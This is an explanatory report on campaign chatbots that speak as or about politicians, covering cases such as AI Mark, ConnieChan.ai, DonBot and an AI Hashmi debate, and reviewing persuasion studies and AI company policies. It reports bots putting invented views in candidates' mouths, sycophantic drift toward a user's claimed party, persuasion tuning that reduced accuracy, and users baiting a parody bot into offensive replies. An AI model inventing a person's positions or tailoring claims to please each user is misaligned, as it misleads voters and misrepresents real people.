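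A reporter for PoliticsHome's *I Spoke To Britain's First AI MP* (2025) talked to the bot for an hour on launch day. Most of its answers followed the Labour line. But when the reporter asked about past Labour governments, it said that Tony Blair's decision to go to war in Iraq had divided the party and damaged public trust. Sewards had never spoken publicly about Iraq. He said the bot was drawing on his policy positions and other responses he had given it. Because the answer was mild and many Labour MPs would agree with it, a constituent would have had no reason to doubt that it was his. The bot also wrote a dating profile for Sewards, who is married with children.

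Sewards tightened the restrictions after this. The bot needed some freedom to have a useful conversation, but even a little more freedom made another dating profile more likely. After thousands of conversations, many of them with people trying to break it, he had restricted it so far that it responded only to key phrases. He also read every transcript in case a constituent had asked for help. Some had asked about potholes, street lighting and housing, but he concluded that the bot had saved no time.

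Anno's team started with a narrow bot and widened it as people wrote more answers, whereas Sewards started with a broad one and kept cutting it back. Staffing probably explains part of the difference, since Anno had a team of engineers and volunteer experts and Sewards had a small office. The source material also played a part, because a manifesto is written to say what a candidate would do, while an MP's speeches and letters cover whatever happened to come up. A model that has to answer from those speeches and letters will often need to fill gaps, most likely with what a typical member of the party would think.

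Some critics object to such bots no matter how well they work. Lib Dem Voice's *AI Chatbots should not play a role in our parliamentary democracy* notes that Neural Voice had gone further in 2024 by running an AI version of its chairman, Steve Endacott, as an independent candidate for Parliament in Brighton.

### AI-written answers in a voter guide

In 2024, three candidates for the Pennsylvania House of Representatives used AI to answer a questionnaire for a Lancaster voter guide and to "help describe their policy views". In *Shapiro parodies and chatbot phone banks*, Huangpu credits the local news organization LNP with the story.

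Using AI to write a candidate's answers to a voter guide questionnaire is safer in most respects than using a chatbot. Voters don't interact with the AI, they all see the same answers, and the candidate can read those answers before submitting them. Campaign staff have long drafted such answers. By submitting them, the candidate adopts the positions they contain, so the guide does not misattribute anything.

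Voter guides question candidates to learn what they think. A staff member who doesn't know the candidate's view on, say, school funding has to ask, but a model will supply a view, as GPT-4 Turbo did in the *Question Time* experiment for questions that the real panellists had dodged. A candidate in a hurry might then sign a position they first saw in the model's answers, and might feel little attachment to it once in office. The answers also become part of the candidate's public record, and another chatbot may later retrieve them as evidence of what the candidate believes.

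### Chatbots in the 2026 campaigns

The best-documented case from 2026 comes from Wisconsin's Supreme Court election that spring. Deseret News (2026) reports that Defend Our Courts, a PAC aligned with the Democrats, hired Convos to text voters in support of Chris Taylor, a former state legislator. Convos trained its chatbot on Taylor's voting history, her policy positions and practical details about the election. A text obtained by Wisconsin Public Radio described the sender as "a virtual assistant" that would answer questions about Taylor's record until election day. Like Ashley, the chatbot did not pose as the candidate. It belonged to an outside group, as Dean.Bot did.

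A candidate for judge is an awkward subject for a chatbot. Judges are supposed to decide each case on its merits, so judicial candidates avoid promising how they will rule. But a legislator's votes show clearly what she wanted the law to be. A voter who asked about abortion could get an accurate summary of Taylor's votes as a legislator and mistake it for a forecast of her rulings.

Defend Our Courts texted more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 replied, or about 1 percent, far below the rate Vector Political reports for its own texts. The companies may count differently, and an appeal from an unfamiliar PAC may interest fewer people than one from a candidate. Taylor won by a large margin, so the chatbot is unlikely to have decided the election.

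Other campaigns also wanted to use chatbots to listen to voters. Ace Parsi, the House candidate in West Virginia, told CBS News that his campaign tried to make people feel "seen and listened to" and saw the chatbot as another way to do that. Vendors sell chatbots for this purpose too. According to NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, the bots gather data on what each voter wants, which campaigns use to shape later messages. Campaigns can learn a good deal this way about worries that pollsters didn't think to ask about. But voters may tell a friendly chatbot more than they would knowingly enter in a campaign's database, especially if the chatbot writes in the candidate's voice.

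It is hard to establish how many of these bots do so because clients prefer not to go public, vendors told NPR. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political said one reason is that it is "very muddy" how the public will take it. Convos encourages clients to disclose the AI in the opening text but doesn't require it, although its chief executive, Tom Carroll, told Deseret News that the approach will work only if campaigns are open about it.

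### Promises, corrections and private answers

Campaign chatbots can help voters learn about a candidate's policies. Most voters will never meet a candidate, and a candidate for a state legislature cannot personally answer 10,000 texts. A bot can explain a tax plan in Spanish at three in the morning and answer follow-up questions. Without it, voters would often get no answer, or one from a general chatbot that has no access to the campaign's documents. Politicians have also long let other people speak for them. Speechwriters draft their words, and volunteers explain their policies on doorsteps without a script.

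A chatbot that speaks as a candidate is more like a campaign volunteer than a speechwriter, because a politician who delivers a speech has at least seen it. But voters don't usually treat what a volunteer says on a doorstep as the candidate's word, and speaking in the first person encourages them to trust the chatbot more than that. If a voter asks whether the candidate will keep the local hospital open, the chatbot might answer, "Yes, I'll fight to keep it open." Even if the candidate has never heard of the hospital, the voter has received what sounds like a promise.

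Courts do not enforce campaign promises, so a promise binds a politician only through the embarrassment of breaking it. That depends on other people knowing about the promise and on the politician being unable to disown it. A private chatbot weakens both conditions. Even if a voter produces a screenshot, the campaign can blame the software, an excuse already available from Dean.Bot's warning. A campaign would then gain votes from the bot's good answers without taking responsibility for its bad ones. It would be fairer to hold the campaign to whatever its bot tells people until the campaign issues a correction, as it would have to do for a leaflet. Anno's system came closest to this standard because its answers mostly restated a platform he had already published.

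Correcting a bot requires people to read its conversations. If each of the 10,000 Wisconsin conversations took two minutes to read, reading them all would take about 330 hours, or roughly three people working full time for the three weeks the texting lasted. A group that can text a million voters can afford that, so the volume of messages is a poor reason to leave them unread. The correction also has to reach the voter who got the wrong answer. A texting company can do this because it has everyone's number, but Dean.Bot's visitors were anonymous and nobody could contact them afterward.

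Ashley analyzed voters' profiles to steer each call towards the issues they cared about. Canvassers do this too, and it is not dishonest to discuss schools with parents and pensions with retired people. It would be dishonest for a bot to tell a tenant that the candidate supports rent control and a landlord that she opposes it. None of the reporting on these bots describes such a case.

A campaign chatbot could give voters contradictory answers without anyone intending it. Language models tend to agree with the user, and in the German tests described above, ChatGPT's answers moved towards a party when the user claimed to lead it. A campaign persona has the same tendency unless its developers train or instruct it otherwise. Only the campaign could search the transcripts for contradictions.

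Team Mirai's AI Interview app, which questions people about proposed laws, publishes each session anonymously for anyone to read. A campaign could do the same with its chatbot's conversations. Some voters would be less frank if they knew that strangers might read the exchange, and removing names doesn't always hide who wrote something. Publishing only the chatbot's side would largely avoid both problems and still let a reporter check whether it has given voters conflicting accounts of the candidate's policy on an issue such as rent.

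### How much the candidate's consent settles

A politician's consent to a chatbot settles one complaint, that the company behind it stole their voice. Phillips might have had that complaint against Dean.Bot if nobody asked him.

"AI Mark" is a good test of the wider claim because Sewards consented to it almost as fully as he could have. He supplied the material, recorded the voice, tested the bot before launch and promoted it. It still expressed views on Iraq that he had never voiced in public, because he had agreed to the system before it produced its answers. The Lancaster candidates, if they read what they submitted, had agreed to particular sentences, which is a much stronger kind of consent. Anno's consent fell between the two, since he had approved the platform but not each paraphrase of it.

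A candidate's consent, however strong, does not protect voters from being misled. If a persona gets a pension policy wrong, a retired voter is equally misinformed whether or not the candidate consented. A researcher who builds a clearly labelled bot from a party's manifesto, without asking the party, may leave users better informed than an authorized bot would. Other people can also have a stake, such as the constituents who wrote to Sewards about their own problems. He could not consent on their behalf to a company using the correspondence.

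The best argument for requiring a politician's consent is that it tends to bring supervision. A politician who has put their name to a bot will hear about its mistakes and has a reason to fix them, as Sewards did almost immediately after PoliticsHome's test. When a super PAC builds a bot without the candidate, the person best able to recognize a wrong answer may have no access to the transcripts and no authority to change anything. Consent does little for voters if the candidate never checks the bot after agreeing to it.

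### How persuasive a campaign chatbot could be

Two large studies from December 2025 give some idea of how much such bots can shift voters' opinions. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,306 Americans about two months before the 2024 presidential election. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot arguing for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and measured the person's preference on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, roughly four times the effect measured for video advertisements in the two previous elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump.

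The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where 1,530 and 2,118 people took part before national elections in 2025. Chatbots there moved supporters of the opposing candidate by about 10 points. The effects were smaller in the United States probably because voters had already heard so much about Trump that a conversation could add little.

The chatbots persuaded people mainly with facts and evidence, and they were much less persuasive when Lin and colleagues barred them from using these. Some of the claims they presented as facts were false, and in all three countries the chatbots arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims.

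In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied what makes a chatbot persuasive by testing 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants in Britain. Conversations with the models were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message on the same issue. When the researchers contacted people again a month later, 36 to 42 percent of the initial effect remained.

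Further training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51 percent, and better prompts raised it by up to 27 percent. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point on average. The voter profiles that Ashley used may therefore matter less for changing minds than many people fear. Tuning a campaign persona to persuade is the greater danger, because the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A vendor that optimizes a candidate's bot to win people over could unintentionally make it worse at describing what the candidate stands for.

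These effects would shrink in a real campaign. Both studies used people who had agreed to take part and stayed for the conversation, whereas about 99% of the Wisconsin recipients never replied. Even if the bot had changed one vote in every ten conversations, a very generous assumption, Taylor would have gained about 1,000 votes from 1.1 million people. A shift of a few points on a scale also changes a vote only when someone is close to undecided. Such small effects could still matter in a close local race, and they would matter more if voters came to the chatbot themselves, as they did with Anno's.

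The chatbots in the American, Canadian and Polish experiments argued for candidates, and those in the British study argued for policies. None of them posed as a politician, so nobody yet knows how doing so would change a chatbot's effect on voters. It might make an argument more convincing to people who like the candidate, or make a policy detail seem more official. It might also backfire, since many voters distrust politicians and would take the same facts more seriously from a neutral assistant. The companies that sell these bots could test this cheaply by giving half of a client's contacts a bot that speaks as the candidate and the other half one that speaks about the candidate. None has published the results of such a test.

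### Chatbots that spoke for Democrats and Republicans

The closest experiment gave chatbots the identity of a party supporter rather than a named politician. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2025 study in which 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans chose a political issue and described their position on it. GPT-4.1 then discussed the issue with them in up to four exchanges. The researchers assigned the chatbot's party and its opinion separately and at random. A Democrat who opposed tariffs could talk to a "Democrat" or a "Republican" chatbot, and either one might agree or disagree with them.

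Before and after the conversation, participants rated how warmly they felt towards each party's supporters and guessed how much those supporters would agree with them, both on scales of 0 to 100. The researchers compared each group with people who had talked to an agreeable chatbot from their own party. A chatbot from the other party that agreed with participants raised their warmth towards that party by 4.3 points and reduced the distance they saw between their own position and the party's by 11.3 points. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them lowered their warmth towards that party by 2.3 points and increased the distance they saw by 5.4 points. Participants' own positions on the issue hardly changed in any group.

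Kim and colleagues present this as a way to reduce hostility between the parties. Americans tend to overestimate how extreme the other side is, so a Republican chatbot that agrees with a Democrat may correct a false belief. But the researchers had assigned the chatbot's opinion at random, so it was not evidence of where either party stood. Participants still inferred something about the party from it, even though they knew they were talking to an AI. A position wrongly attributed to a party would spread in this way, and a notice that the speaker is a machine would not have stopped it.

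Participants rated chatbots that defied a party's stereotype as less representative of the party than chatbots that fitted it. This seems to have weakened the effect without removing it, since the effect was somewhat larger among the 1,456 people who had correctly identified the chatbot's assigned stance. The immediate results may still be overstated, because some participants could have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Kim and colleagues treat these results as an upper limit on any lasting change.

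At least four weeks later, 1,627 of the participants answered the questions again in what looked like an unrelated survey. Nearly all of the differences had disappeared, but people whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still placed their party's supporters 3.9 points further from themselves than the comparison group did. This one remaining result could be a fluke, although it was still statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. If it holds up, a few minutes with a chatbot can leave people feeling out of step with their own party for at least four weeks, which would be useful to the party's opponents rather than to its own campaign.

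## Chatbots built to imitate an opponent

An opponent who builds a bot of a candidate may welcome bad answers that would alarm the candidate's own campaign. American candidates have openly built bots of their opponents at least three times since 2024. Scott Wiener's campaign in San Francisco built a bot to mock Connie Chan. In Virginia, Bentley Hensel built one that was supposed to represent Don Beyer accurately, and John Reid debated an AI version of Ghazala Hashmi.

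### How ConnieChan.ai worked

Wiener, a state senator, and Chan are both Democrats, and were competing for the congressional seat that former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi was giving up. Wiener had won the June primary by 40.7 percent to 29.7, according to *Fake Outrage Season Is Here* (2026), an article by GrowSF, a local political group that backs him. Gazetteer SF's *A parody Connie Chan chatbot is Scott Wiener’s newest tactic* reports that the web address dates from June 16. That was about seven weeks before the site opened, so the campaign probably had time to test the bot.

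The site looked like an ordinary chatbot and ran on Claude, Anthropic's language model. It introduced "Connie" as "the world's first AI trained to say 'no' to anything you ask". Visitors could type a question or click on a topic to see narrower ones. The public transit topic, for example, offered "Making Buses Slower", which brought up Chan's vote against the bus lane on Geary Boulevard.

The bot treated very different kinds of evidence alike, presenting all of it in the voice of a politician cheerfully confessing. Barmann found that under "Silencing Live Music" it brought up Chan's vote against turning the Castro Theatre into a music venue, which is a matter of record. It also pointed to a newspaper article and the charge that she had "tried to sabotage" the Outside Lands festival over its permits, which is an interpretation of what she did. Another answer was about a Reddit complaint that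 she had stared at her phone during a public meeting.

The bot usually deflected questions on anything else, so visitors could learn what Chan had blocked but hardly anything about what she wanted to do.

The campaign also kept visitors' conversations for 90 days, according to its privacy policy, and a small number of staff read them to fix bugs and find out what people asked, so that the campaign could "write better content". The policy told people not to type anything sensitive, but Gazetteer SF found no such warning on the main page or in the chat window. Anyone who thought the bot was Chan's own and described a problem with a landlord would have been giving that information to her rival's campaign.

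### From the billboards to the apology

The site opened on Monday, August 3, with two billboards in the Richmond District, which Chan represents on the city's Board of Supervisors. Waldron (2026) reports in *‘Apologize and take it down’* that the bot received 5,058 questions in 27 hours, or about three a minute. Jason McDaniel, a political scientist at San Francisco State University, told Gazetteer SF that attack ads have very little effect on voters, but that this one's novelty might help by attracting news coverage.

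The bot attracted coverage for its replies about Chan's accent and citizenship, not for the bus lane. Chan was born in Hong Kong, moved to the United States from Taiwan at 13, and speaks English as a second language. Her campaign asked the bot about both subjects and gave reporters screenshots of the replies, which *Group of SF Democratic Women Rally to Support Scott Wiener* (Barmann, 2026) quotes. Asked about her accent, the bot replied, "I'm afraid my San Francisco accent is so thick I can barely understand myself." It described her citizenship status as "classified under the 'further study' act of 2047" and said that she could not comment before a public hearing.

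The second reply shows how the bot's running joke could go wrong. Its character delays everything with studies and hearings, which works as satire about a bus lane but implies that an immigrant's citizenship is unsettled when that is the subject. The Constitution requires House members to have been citizens for at least seven years, so the joke also casts doubt on whether Chan could take the seat.

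On Thursday, Pelosi, who had endorsed Chan in May, published a letter condemning the bot. She compared one reply to birtherism, the false claim that Barack Obama was born abroad. Maxwell reports that nine other Democratic women in Congress, two city supervisors and several Democratic clubs supported the letter. They objected to "artificial intelligence putting words in our mouths".

Wiener at first defended the site. On Friday afternoon, Sam Singer, a crisis consultant, told Waldron that Wiener should apologize and take it down. Wiener did both about three hours later and removed the billboards too. He said the experiment had "missed the mark". Other consultants Waldron interviewed disagreed about whether the stunt had worked.

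The race went on for another three months, and the bot's effect can't be determined from how it went. Chan had been gaining before the site opened. A poll her campaign commissioned in late July put her at 40 percent and Wiener at 45. AI remained an issue in October, when the candidates argued over who would regulate it more aggressively (Miller, 2026, *Two progressives, one congressional seat*). In a later debate, Chan questioned Wiener's independence because a group with AI money had spent millions supporting him (Zhou, 2026, *Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate*). Wiener won the election, and Chan conceded on November 4 (Zhou and Rivano Barros, 2026, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*).

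### Who was to blame for the accent joke

Wiener accused Chan's staff of bombarding the bot with "malicious" questions to provoke an offensive reply, according to Axios' *Scott Wiener's AI chatbot controversy, explained* (2026). His campaign counted 109 questions about Chan's accent, race, gender, appearance or citizenship, and attributed them to a couple of users. If all 109 came during the 27 hours for which the campaign counted questions, they made up about 2 percent of the total. Chan denied that her campaign had orchestrated the prompts, although Maxwell reports that her campaign did ask the bot about her accent and citizenship.

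Such replies came after baiting, so a voter who clicked through the topics on housing and buses would probably never have seen them. The baiting is also some evidence that the campaign did not plan jokes about Chan's origins, since it could have made them a topic if it had wanted them.

But it is a weak excuse for the replies themselves. A campaign that advertises a mocking bot on billboards in a close race should expect hostile questions from its opponents. Mark Sewards, an MP, had already found that many people who talked to his bot were trying to break it, even though he was only offering help to constituents. David Evan Harris, who lectures at UC Berkeley's business school, told Axios that campaigns should anticipate offensive output because the racial and gender bias of AI systems is well known.

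Valentin Hofmann of the University of Munich, who studies racial prejudice in language models, reviewed the replies for the San Francisco Chronicle. He thought the bot had come across details of where Chan grew up and tried, unsuccessfully, to joke about how she speaks. He said stereotypes about accents are particularly hard to remove from a model because they can be encoded in subtle ways. But this bot could be fixed without removing them. By the end of the week, it answered questions about Chan's accent or citizenship by saying it had no information on them, which the campaign could presumably have had it do from the start.

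Wiener's campaign also maintained that the bot had rejected the provocations. This is narrowly true of the citizenship reply, in which the bot declined to answer. Pelosi's side still found that reply the most offensive, because the way the bot declined carried the insinuation. A filter that checks only whether a model has refused a question would let the reply through.

### Parody in the first person

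Wiener defended the bot by saying that the site clearly identified itself as parody and that "no reasonable person" would think it was Chan's. His spokesman, Joe Arellano, defended its accuracy. "No lies were told in the making of this AI chatbot," he wrote to Gazetteer SF, calling it "100% Connie Chan's record".

The first part is convincing for people who used the site, but the second is true only of the votes. In the Castro Theatre dispute, Barmann notes, many of the city's progressives feared that the building would never show films again. The bot listed Chan's vote under "Silencing Live Music". The vote is real, but the satirist supplied the motive, and the first person makes it sound like Chan's own admission. The personas of European Parliament members also gave invented reasons that no voting record could disprove, though in their case the invention was an error rather than deliberate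 satire.

Satirists have always imitated politicians, and a rule against it would be a bad one. In 2008 Tina Fey, playing Sarah Palin on *Saturday Night Live*, said "I can see Russia from my house!" The line was a fair parody of something Palin had said about Alaska. Many people later came to believe that Palin had said it herself, even though it came from an actress on a comedy show. So first-person parody sometimes led people to misquote politicians long before chatbots existed.

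The San Francisco case differs in two ways. First, Fey's writers settled on the line before the broadcast, but a voter could see the accent joke before anyone on Wiener's campaign had read it. Second, the satirist was the other candidate. A comedian can mock both sides and has less to gain if people still believe something false after the joke.

Critics also called the bot sexist. Ian Krager, Chan's spokesman, said that a man should never "put words in a woman's mouth". 48 Hills' *Wiener’s racist, sexist Anthropic AI chatbot attacks Chan* (2026) makes the same objection. Its author, Tim Redmond, discloses in the article that his daughter works for Chan's campaign. Chan told a television crew that "mocking women and mocking the immigrant community is unacceptable", according to 48 Hills' *Wiener’s attacks on Chan backfire, badly* (2026).

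Other prominent Democratic women rejected the charge. Nancy Tung, who chairs the party in San Francisco, said there was "a lot of fake outrage about this chatbot", and the donor Susie Tompkins Buell called the accusation of racism "just absurd". They were organizing a rally for Wiener at the time. Almost everyone who gave an opinion on the bot had already chosen a candidate, so their statements are poor evidence of what undecided voters thought of it.

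The charge of sexism is harder to assess than the one about the accent. Wiener's campaign would plausibly have built the same bot to mock a male opponent with the same record, and most of the bot's jokes had nothing to do with Chan being a woman. But speaking for someone who cannot interrupt is unpleasant whoever does it, and Pelosi's letter connected the practice to women's long effort to have their own voices heard in politics. Harris's objection does not depend on gender. He considers impersonating a candidate with AI unhealthy, whether as deception or parody.

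Krager also complained that Wiener was "bought and paid for by Big AI". A PAC that supported Wiener had received $500,000 from Public First, a PAC funded by Anthropic. But any developer can pay to use Claude, so the donation doesn't suggest that Anthropic helped build the bot.

Campaigns can use AI satire without impersonating a real person. In May 2026, the political group Garry's List released a video in Mandarin in which an AI-generated son tells his mother that his company is leaving California because of a wealth tax. *Uncanny ads and partisan chatbots* (Pho, 2026) reports that the video disclosed its use of AI and named its main funders. The video's argument may be as one-sided as Wiener's, but it isn't attributed to a real person who would then have to deny making it.

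### DonBot

Hensel built DonBot for a more serious purpose, to take Beyer's place in an online debate on October 17, 2024. Hensel was running as an independent for a safely Democratic House seat in northern Virginia, and Beyer, the incumbent, had turned down further debates, saying a September forum had been enough. Gizmodo's *Congressman Refuses to Debate, so His Opponent Is Using an AI Stand-In* reports that the bot used OpenAI's technology and drew on Beyer's official websites, his press releases and data from the Federal Election Commission.

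When Reuters tested DonBot, most of its answers to policy questions were straightforward. But it answered that Beyer had not endorsed anyone for president, when he had endorsed Kamala Harris.

The choice of sources probably explains the mistake. House rules keep campaign material off members' official websites, and the Federal Election Commission records money rather than endorsements. The underlying model had probably finished training before Harris became a candidate in July 2024. If so, DonBot had no document that mentioned the endorsement, and took that absence as evidence that it hadn't happened. Takahiro Anno's avatar handled gaps better by apologizing when it had no answer. As Gizmodo suggests, using a narrow set of sources may have made wild inventions less likely, but it also made this kind of error more likely.

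A visitor had little chance of noticing the mistake, because the answer contained no joke and sounded like something a cautious congressman might say. In a Democratic district three weeks before a presidential election, it could also have annoyed the voters Beyer most needed. There is no sign that Hensel intended this, but he controlled both the documents and the software, and he had much less reason than Beyer to look for such mistakes. Dean.Bot's makers did not control their candidate either, but they wanted him to win.

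Legal experts told Reuters that the bot was probably lawful as long as Hensel made clear that he was not talking to the real Beyer. The name DonBot helps make that clear but, like the warning on Dean.Bot, does not help people spot a wrong answer.

### The AI version of Ghazala Hashmi

A year later, Reid used the same idea in a statewide race. He was the Republican candidate for lieutenant governor of Virginia, and his opponent, Democratic state senator Hashmi, had declined to debate him. In October 2025 he staged an online debate against an AI version of her and openly said it was AI. Its answers reportedly came from her public statements. Hashmi won the election the following month.

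Debating a chatbot that imitates an absent opponent has some merit. Leading candidates often avoid debates because they have little to gain, and voters then never hear them answer a challenge. Opponents have traditionally responded by debating an empty chair, which draws attention to the absence but tells voters nothing about the absent candidate's policies. A chatbot that repeats the candidate's real positions could be more informative.

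A debate tests how candidates respond to attacks as well as what positions they hold. Suppose Reid accused Hashmi of supporting a tax increase that she had never discussed. She could deny it, explain a vote or attack his record. An imitation built from old statements has no reply to a new accusation, so it must either repeat something general, which looks evasive, or make up an answer. It could also concede a point that the real candidate would have contested, much as some of the European Parliament personas switched their votes.

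All this favors the person staging the debate, even if every sentence from the imitation is an accurate quotation. Reid's side produced both halves of the exchange, and nobody working on it wanted Hashmi to do well. Hensel had the same conflict of interest, despite his stated aim of accuracy. Both could have reduced it by letting a neutral group, such as a local newspaper, choose the questions and run the bot, or by publishing the source of each answer. Reporters could then check the bot even if the opponent refused to help correct it.

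### What a screenshot leaves out

Many people encounter a campaign stunt only in a screenshot, a short clip or a quotation. A visitor who missed the parody label on ConnieChan.ai could still notice topics like "Blocking Housing", which no candidate would use to advertise herself. Someone who sees one reply in a screenshot has fewer clues, and a visible web address adds to the confusion because it consists of Chan's name. From the reply about Geary Boulevard, this reader would correctly learn how she voted but might also believe that she had admitted to enjoying delays. The citizenship reply is too silly for many people to take as her own words, but it could still make them doubt her citizenship. A label would not entirely prevent this, because a joke can raise doubts even when readers know it didn't come from her.

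The accent joke also differs between reports. Barmann's version refers to a "San Francisco accent", which allows Wiener's supporters to read it as a harmless line about the city. The 48 Hills version doesn't mention San Francisco. It describes the accent as "so thick I can't understand myself", which is plainly a joke about an immigrant's English. The bot may have produced both versions, since a language model can word its answer differently each time, or somebody may have shortened the line. The campaign's records could have shown which happened, but if the campaign followed its own privacy policy, it had deleted the last of them by about November 5, two days after the election.

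The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the affair, *AI Chatbot in San Francisco Congressional Race Sparks Racism and Sexism Backlash*, describes the bot as impersonating Chan "in a misleading and harmful way" but does not mention that Wiener presented it as parody. An AI wrote the entry, which does not represent the OECD's official views, according to a notice on the page. If someone quotes the description without that notice, readers could mistake it for the OECD's own judgment.

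DonBot's answers are the most likely of the three to deceive people once copied. A reader who saw only the sentence about endorsements would believe Beyer had stayed neutral and have no reason to look it up. Regular users also have less reason to check such a bot when it is right more often.

A clip of the AI Hashmi could also mislead viewers into thinking that the real Hashmi took part in the debate. They might conclude that she had faced Reid and done badly, when the event took place because she had stayed away. Correcting one of the AI's answers would not undo that impression.

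A label inside each reply, such as "Parody by the Wiener campaign", would be more likely to remain when the reply is copied than a label at the top of the page, although anyone could still crop it out. Writing in the third person is safer because a sentence like "Connie Chan voted against the Geary bus lane" means the same thing in a screenshot as on a website. But it is much less funny, and it would not have helped Hensel or Reid, who needed an opponent that could reply.

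## What AI companies and social networks allow

Wiener's campaign ran ConnieChan.ai on Anthropic's Claude, and Hensel built DonBot on OpenAI's technology. Each company could have stopped the bot that used its technology by suspending an account. In early 2024 both companies banned campaign chatbots in almost the same terms. OpenAI has kept its ban, but Anthropic has dropped its own.

### How the rules have changed since 2024

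In January 2024, OpenAI barred people from building applications for political campaigning, saying it did not yet know how effective its tools might be for personalized persuasion. Fung's *OpenAI sets rules to combat election misinformation. It's been tried before* reported that the restrictions also covered chatbots posing as candidates or government officials. Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* described a similar ban, which applied even with a candidate's consent, since candidates themselves could not use Claude to build chatbots that "pretend to be them".

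OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, still ban impersonation and political campaigning. They also ban using a real person's image or voice without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help page from around September 2026, defines campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. It bans building public-facing campaign chatbots and generating campaign emails and texts. Messages tailored to particular voters are banned even if a person checks them before they are sent. But a campaign may have the model draft a speech that a person will deliver, so it could use a generated paragraph on pensions at a rally but not in an email to 50,000 supporters. OpenAI wants the restrictions to give the public and governments more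 time to adapt to AI. A company like Convos would break these rules if it ran its texting bots on OpenAI's models.

Anthropic loosened its policy in two steps. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) ended the general ban on campaign content from September 15, 2025, after users complained that it got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing, but kept the bans on deception and voter targeting. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared that policy with its replacement of November 12, 2026, and found that the new one also dropped the ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting". Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, but dropping a ban is a substantive change. The older policy still applied to campaigns that used Claude in the midterms on November 3, 2026.

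Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* prohibits creating content or running systems that "falsely appear to come from or on behalf of a real candidate" or campaign. Any chatbot that talks to the public must disclose that it is an AI, at the start of each session or in the interface. Anthropic's general ban on impersonation exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction", which would probably cover ConnieChan.ai. However, separate bans on humiliating individuals and on misleading information about candidates have no such exemption, and the bot's reply about Chan's accent might well break the ban on humiliation.

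Google bans impersonation without disclosure in its generative AI products, according to Search Engine Journal's summary of the policy Google revised in December 2024. Swipe Insight's *Google Updates Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy with Clearer Guidelines* adds that Google can make exceptions for education, documentary work, research and art when the benefits substantially outweigh the risks.

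Meta and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, have published much less about how campaigns may use their models. In *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, Bernard (2026) found that Meta's election statement covered its social networks but described no safeguards for its chatbot or its open-weight Llama models. The Llama terms do ban creating or promoting disinformation. Bernard found no clear election policy at xAI and cited a San Francisco Standard report that Grok will readily endorse candidates.

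### Labels on political advertisements

Google has required labels on synthetic election ads since November 2023. The rule applies to verified election advertisers whose ads inauthentically depict real or realistic-looking people or events. It covers images, video and audio (Google, 2023) but does not mention text. Google's *Update to our policy on Disclosure requirements for synthetic content (July 2024)* (2024) added a box that advertisers must tick. Google then generates the label itself in some formats, such as Shorts on phones, as Search Engine Land's *Google tightens disclosure rules for synthetic content in political ads* explains. Edits that don't affect an ad's claims, such as cropping, need no label, according to Chapman in *Google to require disclosure for political ads that use AI*.

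The rule also depends on what Google counts as an election ad. In the United States, Google's *Political content* lists federal, state and territorial candidates, officeholders and parties, and state and territorial ballot measures. An ad about a nonpartisan race for mayor would usually fall outside this definition, although voters know least about local candidates and could most easily misjudge them.

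Meta announced a similar disclosure rule for political advertisers in November 2023. Bernard reports that by 2026 it was also using C2PA, a standard for attaching information about a file's origin, to identify AI-generated content in ordinary posts. Twitter, now X, introduced a rule against deceptive synthetic media in 2020 and has long allowed parody accounts that identify themselves as parody. OpenAI refuses political ads on ChatGPT, so it has none to label, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). Brazil and the European Union also impose legal duties on platforms.

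| Company and date | What it restricts | Scope | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Campaign chatbots and mass campaign messages | All users, even with the candidate's consent | Internal work, and words that a person will deliver |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Content or systems that falsely appear to come from a candidate or campaign | All users, including customers of resellers | General impersonation rule exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction |
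| Google, December 2024 | Impersonation without disclosure | Google's generative AI products | Possible for education, documentaries, research and art |
| Google, November 2023 and July 2024 | Unlabelled synthetic content in election ads | Images, video and audio | Edits that don't affect the ad's claims |

### What the model maker, the host and the network can see

When a bot runs on an AI company's servers, the company can examine the system prompt and the conversations, block particular answers and suspend the account. But it usually can't tell whether the website carries a parody label, whether the candidate agreed to the bot, or whether someone has pasted an answer into an email. A blanket ban like the one OpenAI used against Dean.Bot avoids these questions. Anthropic's narrower rule depends more on circumstances that the text of a conversation often doesn't reveal.

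The service that hosts the bot is better placed to find out. A company such as Delphi or Neural Voice knows its customer, can ask for the candidate's written consent, and can see the conversations and the page they appear on. But it also has a commercial reason not to check too closely, since the campaign is paying it. If a campaign builds and runs its own site, there may be no outside company doing these checks.

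OpenAI requires prior approval for services that give other people direct access to its models, but not for applications that use a model only for their own features. Most vendors of candidate chatbots probably fall into the second group, so OpenAI may first learn of such a chatbot through a complaint. Anthropic's policy also applies to the end users of products built on Claude, so a campaign can't avoid the rules by hiring a vendor. However, Anthropic may not know which campaign is behind the vendor's account.

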